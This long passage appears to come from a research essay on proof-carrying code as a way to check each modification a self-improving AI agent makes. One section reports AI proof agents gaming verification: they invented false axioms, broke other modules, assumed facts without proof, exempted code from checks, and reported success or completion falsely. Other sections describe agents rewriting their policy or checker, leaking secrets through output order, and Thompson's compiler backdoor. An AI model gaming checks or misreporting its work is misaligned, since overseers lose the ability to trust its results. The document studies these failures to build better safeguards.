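Sun argued that the checker was easy to maintain because its 50 proof rules are independent, so a developer can understand or add one without considering the others. This makes each rule easier to review, but the guarantee still depends on every rule being sound. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they set out to formalise the checker. One let certain proof steps through unchecked. Six were unsound rules, some of which hold for ordinary whole numbers but fail when machine arithmetic wraps around. Four were missing checks that a rule's inputs were of the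 right kind, and two were memory errors. That is about one bug per 385 lines, a much higher rate than the estimate for early browsers.

Cai and colleagues used the bugs to forge proofs that a kernel with BCF's checker accepted, including one that worked for any formula. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the bugs. Sun had reported that automated tools found no memory errors on his benchmarks. Legitimate proofs also used the unchecked steps, which made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs for 361 of BCF's evaluation files, but nothing went wrong because the solver was not designed to exploit them.

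Keel is a replacement that accepts the same kind of proofs. Cai and colleagues first wrote a checker in Lean and proved it sound. The argument uses an invariant: every line derived so far follows from the formula that describes the failure. If the last line is "false", no values can satisfy that formula. They then wrote a second version, of about 6,600 lines, in a small subset of C and proved three things about it:

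- It accepts a proof only if the Lean version does.
- It performs no operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input.

A short proof could take the kernel a very long time to check, so Keel sets a limit on time and memory when it starts and rejects the proof if checking exceeds that limit.

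On 1,588 program files, most of them from real projects, kernels with the old and new checkers made the same decisions, accepting 1,226 and rejecting 362. Keel also rejected the forged proofs and did not crash or hang on 64 million automatically altered proofs. Despite its stronger guarantees, it was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of proofs, though it uses slightly more memory. It stores each expression only once, so it can test whether two expressions are equal by comparing two numbers.

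Even after verification, Cai and colleagues must trust their descriptions of machine arithmetic, of the C subset and of the kernel functions that Keel calls. They must also trust the program that prints the C code, the C compiler, and Lean, which checked their proofs. The largest difference from Appel's design is that the eBPF verifier remains trusted. It produces the formula to refute, as a verification-condition generator would. If it produces the wrong formula, Keel will still check the proof correctly, but the proof will be irrelevant.

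The guarantee also required long proofs. The part connecting the C code to the Lean checker has 52,398 lines, and the part about time and memory has another 12,863. Cai and colleagues set the goals and worked out the theorems themselves, and developed the proofs with two AI systems, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What AI systems could prove in 2026

The effort of writing proofs long restricted formal verification to a few critical programs. Verifying the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do much of this work. They gave their system, CryptoProver, the task of verifying Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

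People supplied the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, along with a trusted collection of definitions, axioms and facts about arithmetic. The agent, running on the model Claude Fable 5, had to write all the intermediate specifications and proofs without changing the library's executable code. It finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. A fresh installation of the verifier then confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors. The agent's proofs had less than half as many lines as an existing human-written version.

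The library's original developers reported that three people spent five months on their verification. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the 11.4 hours, because the five months are calendar time and the 11.4 hours exclude preparing the contracts, the trusted library and the order of the proofs. They had also developed their method on this library, which they chose partly because a human proof was available for comparison. In a further test, the system took 15 minutes, at a cost of $4.14, to prove that an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher matched a human-written specification.

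In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), the agents wrote the programs as well as the proofs. They worked in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification, and produced cryptographic routines, network protocols and a messaging client. The verifier discharged 49,280 proof obligations, of which 5,039 concerned a data structure a person had written. For most of the collection, the proofs establish only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. A few routines, including the AES cipher, have proofs that they compute the right result.

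Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand. He bases this on one encryption scheme, comparing about six weeks of work by a junior developer with about six hours of supervising an agent, and calls the comparison illustrative. The proofs also missed some defects. In one protocol, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving a key. Every proof obligation still held because none covered the order of those inputs, and the mistake was discovered only when the program failed to communicate with existing software.

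These results make it more plausible that an agent could supply proofs with its modifications. However, the verifiers in both studies accept a formula when a solver reports that it is proved, so the solver is part of the trusted base. Philipp's agents used Isabelle, whose small core checks each step, for a few formulas that the solvers could not handle. A consumer who wants a small trusted base needs this kind of checking for every formula, or a solver that outputs its proofs, as BCF's does.

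### Passing the check without proving the claim

A producer rewarded for passing a check may find it easier to change the claim than to prove it. It can weaken the specification or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. It can exclude difficult code from verification, or make one module pass by breaking another. It can also change the checker's settings if it has access to them. In each case, the verifier may report success even though nobody has proved the original claim.

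An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had completed 97.1% of the work on Curve25519-dalek. When Sun and colleagues audited the result, they found that 11 of the proofs depended on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs had broken other modules. The agent's instructions prohibited both, but no program enforced them. A program did check a third rule, against changing the specification, and the agent followed that rule in all 451 rounds of work.

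The model was able to find real proofs. When restarted without its long history, it proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. Philipp had a similar problem with one of his agents, which used a command that makes the verifier assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. After he prohibited this, the agent marked sections of code as exempt from verification. He couldn't ban such exemptions because some code legitimately needs them, so he continued to rely on human review.

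In Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer supplies the policy and the proof rules and computes the formula itself, which closes most of these routes. With modern verifiers, the code, specification and proof are often in the same files, so an agent allowed to edit one can also alter the others. The consumer therefore has to keep some inputs fixed by other means. CryptoProver records the specifications and axioms before the agent starts and keeps the copies where the agent cannot access them. It compares them with the agent's version after each round, re-verifies every edited file, and rejects new assumptions and changes to the verification tools.

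CryptoProver accepts or rejects each round of work based on eight such checks, regardless of what the agent reports. Sun and colleagues also ran the same model on the task without these checks or the rest of their system. It stopped after 7.42 hours and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. Sun and colleagues caution that the checks cover only the forms of cheating they thought to include.

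This problem is more serious for the self-modifying agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, because they rewrite the code that reports their results. The fixed runtime around them ignores these reports. It combines its own copy of the theorem with the proof the agent returns and runs Lean on the result, so an agent cannot gain credit by proving an easier theorem. The runtime also rejects proofs with gaps and runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of its files.

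Under these conditions, the agents still improved. The first agent, which made a single attempt at each proof, solved 12.7% of 244 test problems that played no part in selecting agents. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1%. The gain is evidence that a system can change much of how it finds proofs while the standard for accepting them stays fixed.

### Thompson's compiler attack

All these checks are programs, and someone has to compile them. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles. For example, it could recognise the program that checks users' passwords and add code that accepts a second password known to the attacker.

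Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attack needs another step. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then remove both changes from the source code. Anyone who inspects that code and compiles it with the existing compiler will get another compromised compiler.

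The same method would work against a proof checker. A compromised compiler could add an instruction to the checker to accept any proof that contains a certain number. The checker's source code would be correct, and a proof about it would be valid, but the running program would accept unsafe code.

Appel and colleagues discuss two defences. The consumer can build the checker with several independent compilers and run all the resulting versions on each proof, so that an attacker would have to compromise every compiler. The consumer can also examine the compiled checker by hand, which Appel and colleagues consider tedious but possible for the 3,900 machine instructions in theirs. This would be much harder for a solver with hundreds of thousands of lines.

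Accidental compiler bugs can also cause trouble. Appel and his co-authors quote the view that such a bug is unlikely to make a checker accept a false proof, but reply that this may not hold when an adversary can study the compiler and the checker and construct a proof that triggers the bug. An agent with access to the checker and many attempts to pass it would have a similar opportunity.

The compiler needs particular attention when an agent can modify its own tools. If the consumer rebuilds the proof checker with a compiler the agent supplied, the agent can change the checker without touching its source code.

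## Which properties a proof checker can enforce

Even a sound checker built with an uncompromised compiler guarantees only what the policy requires. Most of the policies so far forbid actions, such as overspending or writing to another user's memory. A consumer may also want a modified agent to finish its work or keep a user's password secret. These requirements need other kinds of proof, and a run-time monitor cannot enforce them.

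### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

A run is the sequence of states that a program passes through, which is infinite if the program never stops. A program has many possible runs because its inputs and the timing of events can differ.

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that an agent never spends more than 100 units. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the bad thing as something an observer can detect after finitely many steps and no later event can remedy. A refund doesn't remedy an overspend, because the total was still above 100 at some point in the run. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose continuations all violate it too.

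A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that an agent eventually answers every request. Every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. However long the user has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite record can show a violation. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the agent must answer within ten steps, a record of ten steps without an answer shows a violation.

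Every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. Programmers prove safety with invariants, as in the payment routine, and liveness with a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

A hyperproperty is a condition on a program's whole set of runs. One example is the requirement that nothing an agent posts in public depend on the user's password. If the agent posts the number 7, that run alone doesn't show whether the password affected the post. One would also need to know what the agent would have posted with a different password. Clarkson and Schneider also mention a limit on average response time across all runs, where one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

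### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about future steps or other possible runs. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

- Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
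- If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, so is every continuation. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will correct it.
- Every unacceptable run has an unacceptable finite beginning.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so a monitor cannot enforce liveness or prevent exactly those runs that leak a secret. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer pays for a service, the provider may do nothing except deliver it. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking every other action, but a provider who takes the money and stops altogether also obeys the rule. The stronger requirement, that a paying customer eventually gets the service, is a liveness property.

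A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot prevent a violation, because time keeps passing even if it stops the program. If the limit is instead a number of program steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy than necessary. One example is the rule against sending anything over the network after reading a file, which also blocks harmless messages. The strictest such policy prevents all leaks by forbidding every run.

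In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitoring with static analysis and program rewriting. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. By their definition, it must give the right answer for every program in finite time, so it can enforce only decidable policies, meaning those for which an algorithm can do this. "The program eventually stops" is undecidable, but "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analysis can try every input of that length.

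A monitor can enforce some undecidable policies. Suppose a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that holds the code for starting the computer. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will ever do this, but a monitor can block any attempt when it happens. All policies that monitors can enforce are co-recursively enumerable, which means that some algorithm detects every program that violates the policy, although it may run forever on a program that complies.

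Hamlen and colleagues show that this class includes policies that monitors cannot enforce, although earlier work had treated it as an exact description of what monitors can enforce. In their counterexample, a program announces that it has finished with a resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program and cannot take it back. The policy forbids programs from using a resource after giving it up. A monitor can detect the forbidden use, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict at the time of the announcement whether the program will use the resource again, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

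Program rewriting changes the code before it runs. The new program must obey the policy, and if the original already obeyed it, the new one must behave equivalently. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy is that programs behave as they would if the file weren't there. A monitor cannot enforce this policy because it would have to compare two runs, but a rewriter can, by changing the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. The rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitors can enforce the policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting.

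### Proofs of termination and non-leakage

PCC fits none of these definitions, because it decides whether to accept a program before the program runs, as static analysis does, but may refuse one that obeys the policy. The consumer can admit any program for which someone supplies a valid proof in the checker's logic. Schneider notes that any policy in his formalism for monitors can be turned into conditions to prove, which supports Necula's claim that PCC can enforce whatever run-time checks can. Despite its name, the consumer's safety policy can go further and require liveness or non-leakage.

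Suppose an agent's routine repeats a failed request. It subtracts 2 from a one-byte counter n after each attempt and stops when n = 0. If n starts at 10, the routine stops after five attempts. If n starts at 9, the counter goes 7, 5, 3, 1 and then wraps around to 255. It stays odd forever, so it never reaches zero. A monitor could cut the routine off after some number of attempts, but no finite number of attempts could show that the routine would never stop by itself.

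If the routine instead stops when n < 2, the agent can prove that it terminates:

1. The routine makes another attempt only if n ≥ 2.
2. In that case the subtraction does not wrap, and n ⊖ 2 = n − 2.
3. Each attempt therefore makes n smaller, and n is never below zero.
4. A whole number that is never below zero can decrease only finitely often, so the routine stops.

Since n is at most 255, there are at most 127 attempts. The proof must also assume that each attempt finishes, for example because the network call has a time limit. Necula and Lee's verification-condition generator does not produce termination conditions, because their postcondition has to hold only if the program finishes. A consumer who wants a guarantee of termination needs a generator that also requires a decreasing quantity for every loop. Necula and Lee's packet filters had no loops, so the problem did not arise.

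To prove that a program does not leak secrets, the producer can use self-composition, which turns a statement about two runs into a statement about one. The producer combines the program with a copy of itself that has renamed variables, then proves that if both copies start with the same public data, they give the same public output even if their secrets differ.

For example, suppose a routine outputs 1 if a secret number s is above 50, and 0 otherwise. It never copies s into the output, but it does leak information about it. Self-composition exposes this, because s = 10 gives 0 and s′ = 90 gives 1. Now suppose a routine outputs (p ⊕ s) ⊖ s, where p is public. Its condition is:

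for all p, p′, s and s′: p = p′ ⇒ (p ⊕ s) ⊖ s = (p′ ⊕ s′) ⊖ s′

The left side of the equation simplifies to p and the right side to p′, so the condition is true. A cruder analysis that treats everything computed from a secret as secret would reject this routine.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the technique to any hyperproperty whose violations show up in at most k finite runs, for some fixed k. The producer combines k copies of the program and proves an ordinary safety property of the combination. For some hyperproperties, no fixed k is enough to catch every violation. An example is the requirement that a system never reveal all the shares of a secret across its runs, when it may divide a secret into any number of shares. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete proof method for such properties.

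*Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all those Schneider had seen that express security conditions. TLA is a language for describing system designs, and its existing tools can now verify these conditions for high-level designs of industrial systems. To certify an agent's modification, the consumer would also need a proof that the code follows the design.

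### The objection from undecidability

It may seem that undecidability rules out certifying an agent's modifications. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property.
2. An acceptance check has to decide whether a modification has the property that the policy requires.
3. Therefore, no algorithm can serve as an acceptance check.

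The first premise is Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The spending limit is an example. For any program M that has no access to the account or its counter, one can build a program N that runs M and then pays out 200 units. N exceeds the limit exactly if M stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program exceeds the limit could therefore decide whether any given M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

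The second premise is false. A sound acceptance check must never accept a modification that breaks the policy, but it may reject one that obeys it. The check only has to verify the proof it receives, which takes finite time, and doesn't have to determine whether a modification without a valid proof is unsafe.

Rice's theorem also concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't determine what anyone can prove about a particular one. The repaired payment routine, for example, has an eight-line proof. An agent can also write its modifications in a form that makes the proof easy. It could make N check the remaining allowance just before the payment. The agent could then prove that N stays within the limit without knowing whether M stops.

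Because it requires a proof, the consumer rejects some safe modifications. Suppose M searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true, the original N never pays anything and is safe, but the consumer would still reject it for lack of a proof. Some other safe programs can't be proved safe in the checker's logic at all.

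Static analysis also rejects some harmless programs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of an analysis that ensures termination by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, so it rejects a harmless program that takes 101. Proofs can use facts specific to one program, so they can reduce the number of such rejections, as BCF's proofs did in the Linux kernel.

It is unknown how many useful modifications a self-improving agent would lose in this way. Refusing a modification is safe only if the old version is safe to keep running. If the modification repairs a security hole, the hole stays open until the agent finds a proof.

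*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-improvement. It assigns each program a utility that depends only on what the program computes, and counts a new program as an improvement if its utility reaches a set threshold. As long as some programs reach the threshold and others do not, no algorithm can always tell which ones do. Any evaluator that always gives an answer must therefore accept some programs below the threshold or reject some that reach it.

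This is correct, and a PCC consumer deliberately tolerates wrongful rejections. But Zhang and colleagues also infer that safety cannot rest on the agent's evaluation of itself, because the agent cannot certify the consequences of its modifications in general. This repeats the mistake in the second premise. The agent can't certify every good modification, but it could restrict itself to those it can certify. The paper's appendix defines an evaluator that does this. It accepts a rewrite only with a valid proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing without it. Zhang and colleagues note that this evaluator always gives an answer, since checking a finite proof is decidable. It is incomplete, but it makes no wrongful acceptances if its axioms are true.

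The main text avoids Rice's theorem by judging a program only on its first T steps. This makes the question decidable, but a modification that first overspends at step T + 1 would pass. The proof of the repaired payment routine has no such cut-off because the routine's invariant holds after any number of payments.

Zhang and colleagues give a better reason to distrust self-evaluation, one that doesn't depend on undecidability. An agent that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code and the evaluator that protects the rule. They conclude that something outside the program must protect the rule, which supports PCC's division between producer and consumer. They add that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such protection, but their formal result also allows for hardware or an external runtime. A proof checker that the agent cannot modify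 would qualify.

### An email server that leaks within its specification

A program can have a valid proof and still leak information if its specification allows too many behaviors. Suppose an employee asks his company's email server for a list of his messages. The specification requires the server to return all of his messages and nobody else's, in any order. Allowing any order is useful because the server can return the messages in the order they are stored on disk.

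However, the server could sort the list by date if the employee's boss has received mail from a takeover lawyer, and by sender if not. Both lists satisfy the specification, but an employee who knows the rule can tell from the order whether the lawyer has written. Ten messages have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a single list could carry 21 bits of secret information.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a simpler case. A system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A replacement that always outputs the secret bit reveals the secret, even though every one of its runs was possible in the old system. Removing possible runs never breaks a property of single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty.

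Suppose an agent proves that its new version does only what the old version might have done. The new version then inherits all the old version's safety properties, but it may leak secrets that the old one kept. This is a real risk for an agent's modifications, because optimising a program often means settling a choice that the specification left open.

To exclude the sorting trick, the consumer can require the employee's list to be the same whatever is in his boss's mailbox. If e is the employee's mailbox, and b and b′ are two possible mailboxes of the boss, the condition is:

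for all e, b and b′: reply(e, b) = reply(e, b′)

This condition doesn't cover response time. The server could return the same list in both cases but take longer when the boss has more mail. The consumer can also require equal response times, but this may not be enough if the server shares a computer with other companies' programs in a data centre. The server might write to memory at different moments in the two cases, and another program might detect the difference. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited side effects of this general kind. The specification therefore has to cover everything an attacker might measure.

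The consumer can approve a set of deterministic functions that don't leak, and let the server choose one to use for every request. This is better than prescribing one exact behaviour, which would leave no room for improvement. The set might include functions that sort by date, sender or size, each with a timing that depends only on the employee's own mailbox. Researchers have used a similar approach to prove that a compiler introduces no timing leaks. Each time it runs, the compiler must choose one deterministic behaviour that depends only on non-secret data.

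The choice of function must not depend on secrets either. A single choice among three functions reveals less than two bits, but a self-modifying agent may choose again with every modification. It could send out a long message about the boss's mail by changing the sorting order each day. Every version would still pass its check, because each proof covers only one version. The consumer could limit how often the function changes, or keep the secrets away from the part of the agent that proposes modifications.

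### Six properties and the state of their proofs

Confinement of authority means that an agent uses only the files, accounts and services it has rights to. Schneider describes a policy that lists who has which right to which object. An operation may go ahead only if the list contains the right it needs, and only someone with control over an object may grant rights to that object. A modified agent that obeyed this policy couldn't give itself access to a new account. Identifying all the relevant operations is difficult. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the policy has to treat each one as sending.

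A proof of functional equivalence shows that a new version behaves like the old one, so the old program serves as the specification. This suits modifications meant only to make a program faster, as in Anthropic's test with the training program. The consumer still has to decide which differences matter. A faster program may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the result because computers round after each addition. Requiring strict equivalence would exclude that program and would also preserve any faults in the old version.

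Deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent is even harder than deciding whether a program stops, but for both problems a producer can prove particular cases. Certified compilers such as CompCert and CakeML are the best example of proving equivalence, and CakeML can also compile itself.

| Property | Kind | What the consumer must formalise | State of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Safety | The effects of each instruction, and the addresses that code may read or write | The most mature; certifying compilers produce proofs automatically for type-safe languages |
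| Bounded resources | Safety | The cost of each operation, and the limit | Feasible for small programs; limits in seconds also need a model of the processor's timing |
| Confinement of authority | Safety | Every operation that uses a file, account or service, and the right it requires | Manageable for simple rules; a proof does not cover operations missing from the policy |
| Functional equivalence to the old version | Relation between the runs of two programs | Which outputs and effects must match, and how closely | Mature for some compilers; other programs usually need their own proofs |
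| Non-leakage | Hyperproperty | Which data are secret, and everything an attacker can observe, including time | Good methods for comparing two runs; proofs exist for some compilers and hardware, but large systems remain difficult |
| Termination | Liveness | What counts as finishing, and which outside services must respond | Often automatic for simple loops; harder for programs that wait for other programs or people |

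## Checking every modification against a fixed policy

The proof attached to a modification covers one new version of the agent. That version may then propose another modification, and the developers who write the policy can't know what the thousandth version will look like. They need an argument that carries the guarantee from each version to the next.

### An induction over versions

Call the original agent version 0, the agent after one modification version 1, and so on. The argument has four premises:

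1. Version 0 satisfies the policy.
2. No modification takes effect until it has passed the acceptance check.
3. The checker is sound, so if it accepts a modification to version n, then version n + 1 satisfies the policy.
4. No version can alter or avoid the policy or the checker.

It follows that every version satisfies the policy. Version 0 does so by premise 1. Suppose version n does too, and a modification turns it into version n + 1. By premise 2, the modification passed the acceptance check, which used the original policy and checker by premise 4. By premise 3, version n + 1 therefore satisfies the policy. The same argument applies to each later version. The policy works like a loop invariant, with each modification as one pass through the loop.

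In practice, the step often needs the assumption that version n satisfies the policy, though not if every proof covers the whole new version and the checker runs on a machine the agent can't reach. A producer may prove only that if version n obeys the policy, so does version n + 1. Such a proof can be much shorter, because it can skip whatever the modification leaves unchanged, but it doesn't show that version n + 1 obeys the policy if version n didn't. The assumption also matters if the checker is a file on the agent's own computer and the policy forbids the agent to write to that file. Premise 4 then holds for version n only because version n obeys the policy, and one wrongly accepted version could overwrite the checker.

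### What goes wrong without each premise

If version 0 breaks the policy, it can do damage before it proposes any modification. Version 0 of an AI agent includes a language model, and nobody can prove much about how the model will respond to its inputs. Developers can still establish premise 1 for policies that the surrounding code enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, if all payments go through the repaired payment routine, the agent spends at most 100 units even if the model's purchasing decisions are bad.

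Premise 2 depends on what counts as a modification. An agent can change its behaviour by editing a configuration file, downloading a new library or saving instructions to read later. It can also write a script and run it without installing it. If the acceptance check covers only the agent's source files, all these changes bypass it.

The consumer also has to check each modification against the version that already contains the earlier ones. Suppose an agent with 100 units left to spend proposes one tool that books flights for up to 60 units and another that books hotels for up to 60. Each tool is safe by itself, but each proof assumes that nothing else spends money. If the consumer checks both tools against the current version and then installs both, the agent can spend 120 units.

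The bugs in the Linux proof checker showed how premise 3 can fail. Even a small error rate makes a failure likely over many versions. Suppose each modification has a one in a thousand chance of being faulty and still passing, as it might with an ordinary test suite. If these chances are independent, the probability of accepting at least one faulty modification in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sound checker has no such error rate, so its advantage over testing grows with the number of versions.

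Premise 3 must also cover the moment when one version replaces another. The repaired payment routine has the precondition spent = total. Suppose version 1 has spent 90 units, and installing version 2 resets the counter to 0. Version 2 contains the same routine with the same valid proof, but the routine's precondition is now false, so the two versions together can spend 190 units. The consumer should therefore require a proof that the state left by the old version satisfies the new version's precondition.

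Without premise 4, the agent can avoid a difficult proof by raising the policy's limit from 100 to 1,000 and submitting a valid proof that its new routine stays within 1,000. It can also replace the checker with one that accepts everything. Even after a well-meant upgrade to the checker, this argument no longer applies to the agent.

The conclusion does not show whether later versions are better than earlier ones. A thousand versions, each slower than the last, could all satisfy the spending policy. Excluding them would take a proof of benefit, which is a different and harder requirement.

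### Code that rewrites its own instructions

A verification-condition generator reads a program once, so the formula it produces describes the program only if the instructions stay the same while it runs. If the payment routine overwrote the 100 in its own first line with 200, the formula would describe code that no longer existed. The packet-filter policy avoided this problem by forbidding writes outside a small scratch area. Many agents can avoid it by saving the new version as a file and restarting from it. But some systems, such as hot patchers, have to replace a program's code while it runs.

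Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a logic for self-modifying programs in 2007. According to *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), it treats program code as an ordinary data structure. A proof can then include a claim about which instruction the bytes at some address currently encode, just as it can include a claim about a counter's current value. When the program overwrites the instruction, that claim stops being true and a new one replaces it. The logic also uses separation logic, so a proof about a piece of code can cover only the memory that code uses, and the rest can be inferred to be unchanged. Changing one instruction therefore doesn't require redoing the whole proof.

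Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, used the same idea for a compiler that translates a program into machine instructions while the program is running. The statement {p} c {q} means that if p holds and the instructions c are in memory, execution will reach a state in which q holds and c is still there. In Myreen's logic this is equivalent to:

{p ∗ code c} ∅ {q ∗ code c}

The symbol ∗ means "and", but also requires that its two sides describe separate parts of the machine's state. The empty set in the middle means the statement assumes no fixed code. The instructions now appear in the descriptions of the state before and after, so in other statements of this form the code can differ between the two descriptions.

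The logic also has to account for processors that run instructions from a cache, a temporary copy that doesn't always match memory. Newly written bytes therefore count only as data until a suitable jump updates the cache and makes them safe to execute.

Myreen's compiler accepts a language with eight instructions. To prove the compiler correct, Myreen showed that every step of the program preserves an invariant with three main parts: the machine holds the same stack of values as the original program, the machine code in memory is equivalent to that program, and the processor has reached the corresponding instruction. A second version translates instructions only when the program needs them, so the machine code changes during the run. Its invariant also requires the code generator to be in memory, along with a correct record of what it has translated so far. This invariant describes which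 code may be in memory at any moment without naming one fixed program, and a policy for thousands of future versions of an agent has to do the same.

These proofs take a lot of work. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* objects that Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's method requires handwritten invariants, and calls their specifications too abstract to use in practice. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an automatic analyser with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The analyser handled several of the 2007 test programs, but it extracts only memory-safety properties. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) extends a tool for analysing machine code so that people can prove arbitrary properties of self-modifying programs. It verifies a toy example and only sketches how to verify a realistic hot patcher.

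### Modifications to a running interpreter

An agent might also change the interpreter that runs its programs, and so change what its existing code means. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how to require proofs for such changes. Reflection is a system's ability to inspect and modify itself. Amin uses a reflective tower, in which an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, an interpreter at level 2 runs the level-1 interpreter, and so on upwards. At each level, a memory cell called base-apply holds the rule for applying a function to its arguments. A program at level 0 can replace the rule at level 1, and its later instructions then follow the new rule.

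Researchers have built such towers since the 1980s but found them very hard to reason about. Normally, a programmer can replace 1 + 2 with 3 anywhere in a program without changing the result. If another part of the program can react to how the expression is written, the replacement may change the result. Amin cites a proof by Mitchell Wand that, in one setting of this kind, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables.

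Her solution lets a program propose any modification but allows it to be installed only with a proof. She calls the system being modified the "substrate", the party suggesting a change the "proposer", and the small trusted program that checks the evidence the "gate". The proposer and the gate correspond to the producer and the acceptance check in proof-carrying code. In her main example, the evidence is a Lean proof and the policy is conservative extension, which means that every program that already had a result must keep it, but a program that had none may gain one.

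For example, the expression (2 3 4) means "apply 2 to 3 and 4", which originally makes no sense because 2 is not a function. One modification treats a number in the function position as an instruction to multiply. After this change, (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the modification has a proof and the gate admits it. Another proposal would double every numeric result. (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no valid proof exists, and the gate refuses the modification before it takes effect.

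Conservative extensions can be chained. If version 1 keeps every result of version 0, and version 2 keeps every result of version 1, then version 2 keeps every result of version 0. By induction over versions, using the proofs of preservation, the tower remains a conservative extension of the original however many modifications the gate admits. Functions are the hardest results to compare, because two functions can behave alike without having the same code. Amin compares them together with their captured variables, using a technique adapted from the CakeML compiler.

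Conservative extension preserves the results of programs that already work, but it allows programs that used to stop with an error to keep running. Suppose a payment program mistakenly applies a number as a function just before it pays. The old interpreter stops with an error and no money leaves the account, but under the multiplication rule the program continues and makes the payment. An agent whose safety depends on such errors would need a stronger policy. Also, if each modification has to preserve the results of the current version, a later one can't withdraw the multiplication rule, even if the rule turns out to be a mistake.

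The gate's policy can itself be modified, but only through the gate one level up. Amin suggests using language models to propose modifications, though her short paper reports no experiment with one. She also leaves open which combinations of substrate and gate could never work together.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A new version doesn't always need a new proof. Suppose a compiler has the source code s and performs the translation f, and its developers have proved once that:

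for every program p: f(p) behaves like p

The compiler's own source code s is also a program, so its compiled version f(s) behaves like s. This means f(s) also performs the translation f, and the same proof covers whatever it compiles next, including every later generation of the compiler. CakeML can compile itself in this way, but CompCert can't because its developers wrote it in a different language from the one it compiles.

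This works because the compiler preserves a program's behaviour, which is exactly what the next compiler needs to be correct. Most policies lack this property. For example, a proof that one payment routine stays within 100 units does not show that its replacement will.

The self-compiling compiler is less impressive as an example of self-improvement. If f always gives the same output for the same input, recompiling s with the new executable produces that executable again, so nothing improves after the first round. A compiler that searches through many equivalent translations might keep improving, because a faster version can examine more candidates in the same time. The theorem would still cover every generation if it held for every translation the search might choose. But an agent that adds a new kind of optimisation changes both s and f, and the new translation needs its own proof. The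 first executable also has to be a faithful translation of s, and Thompson's attack shows that nobody can confirm this just by reading the source code.

### Skills from other agents

Agents could also improve by acquiring code from one another. Adam Chlipala, in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, proposes a market in which agents sell skills even to competitors who have good reason to distrust them. The seller supplies a code module with a proof, and the buyer checks the proof before adding the module to its own software.

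A signature would not be enough for such a market. Chlipala gives the example of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. A new maintainer took it over and added a vulnerability that appeared only in specific circumstances related to bitcoin. Checking that the code came from the package's maintainer wouldn't have helped, because the maintainer was the attacker.

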